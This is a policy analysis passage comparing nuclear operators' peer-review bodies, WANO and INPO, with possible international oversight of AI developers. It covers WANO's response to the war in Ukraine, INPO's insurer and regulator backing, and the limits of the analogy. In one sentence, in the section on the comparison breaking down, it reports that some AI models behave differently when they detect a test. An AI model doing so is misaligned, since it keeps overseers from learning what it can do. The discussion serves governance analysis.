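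WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. If a plant keeps failing to solve a problem, WANO asks which other members have dealt with it before, and those members send experts. Refusing would be embarrassing in an industry where senior managers know one another. Their companies also have money at stake, because an accident anywhere threatens them all. Engkvist calls operators "hostages of each other". Engkvist remembers being about to sign contracts to extend the lives of German reactors when the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan ended those plans overnight.

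It is hard to prove that the reviews make plants safer. The findings are secret, and nearly every operator is a member, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare them with. Major accidents are also too rare for researchers to judge the reviews by counting them. Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, was a member. The best argument for WANO is that operators have lent it their most experienced engineers for decades, which they probably would not do if they learned nothing.

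### WANO and Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave WANO a harder test than any AI consortium has faced, because the armed forces of one member's country seized another member's plant. Ukraine's reactors had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. Before the invasion, the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, had arranged to move its future reviews to Paris, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. On 31 March 2022 WANO's board approved transferring all 15 reactors to the Paris centre, as *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reports. The closed Chornobyl plant followed in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

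WANO did not expel the Russian operator, Rosenergoatom. In October 2022, WANO's board passed a resolution promising that no member's plant would become isolated from the industry (World Nuclear News, *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). Engkvist spoke regularly to both the Ukrainian and Russian operators and avoided taking sides. Two years later, members promised support to Zaporizhzhia, the occupied Ukrainian plant, and to Russia's Kursk plant, which was also close to the fighting (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*).

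The Moscow centre still helps run WANO. The centre's chairman, who heads Armenia's nuclear plant, attended a meeting of WANO's governing board in October 2025, according to the Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025).

By contrast, the EUR Association, through which European electricity companies influence the design of future reactors, suspended Rosenergoatom. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia in April 2022, according to *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

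RUSI also describes a drawback of keeping a rival as a member. A Russian official continued to chair an international forum where regulators review new reactor designs, and Russia used the forum to increase trust in reactors that it wanted to export. The commentary still argues that Russia should remain a member of nuclear safety bodies, because the effects of an accident would cross borders, but that governments should reconsider its leadership posts. An AI consortium could similarly let a developer from a rival country join technical exchanges without giving it control of the agenda.

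WANO kept a valuable channel open between engineers in two countries at war, but it could not protect the Zaporizhzhia plant. By late 2022 its staff could hardly get into the plant, and Engkvist acknowledged that the association could not negotiate with governments, so it relied on the IAEA for that. WANO's members remain willing to meet across political divides. More than 400 people from 38 countries attended its general meeting in Tokyo in September 2026, and a Chinese state company will host the next one in Shanghai in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

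### What INPO has behind it

American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its reviews resemble WANO's and are also confidential, but American operators have a stronger financial incentive to act on a bad one. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor review can raise a company's premiums.

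The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has shown the commission its assessment of a plant only twice in roughly two decades. Both times the commission then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Every operator knows that INPO could report its plant too. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

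King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. The later Responsible Care studies add that these outsiders also have to measure the right thing. INPO also dealt with fewer companies, and regulation kept competition between them weak. Its success therefore does not prove that an insurer and a regulator would be enough in a fiercely competitive industry.

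An American AI body could copy much of this arrangement if Congress gave a regulator the power to act on the body's findings. No single regulator could do this for both American and Chinese developers. WANO manages without a world regulator partly because each country already licenses its own plants, so peer review adds to national law instead of replacing it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

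Nuclear operators compete in some electricity markets, but rarely across borders. A Chinese plant cannot take customers from one in Georgia, so its engineers can explain how they organise maintenance with little commercial risk. AI developers sell similar services to the same customers worldwide, so they have much more to lose by letting a rival's reviewers in, and a government might treat what those reviewers learned as a military secret.

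An AI accident would also not necessarily hurt everyone. If criminals use one company's model to rob a bank, some of the company's customers may move to a competitor. A rival government might even welcome the scandal. Only a disaster large enough to frighten the public about AI in general, or to spread beyond the country where it started, would make developers hostages of each other in Engkvist's sense. Many developers say they believe such a disaster is possible, but they have not experienced one, as the nuclear industry did at Chernobyl.

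Reactors are also much easier to inspect than AI models. A plant stays in one place for decades, and an experienced visitor can see a leaking valve or a badly run control room, whereas a model is a file that its owner can copy or change within hours. Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they asked the wrong questions, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Proposals to verify AI commitments therefore often focus on computing hardware.

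Regular reviews of the leading AI developers would need relatively few inspectors. A WANO-sized team of 18 people working for two and a half weeks uses 45 weeks of labour, or about one person's working year, so reviewing ten developers four times a year would take about 40 full-time staff. Finding 40 people whom both American and Chinese companies would allow to see an unreleased model is much harder.
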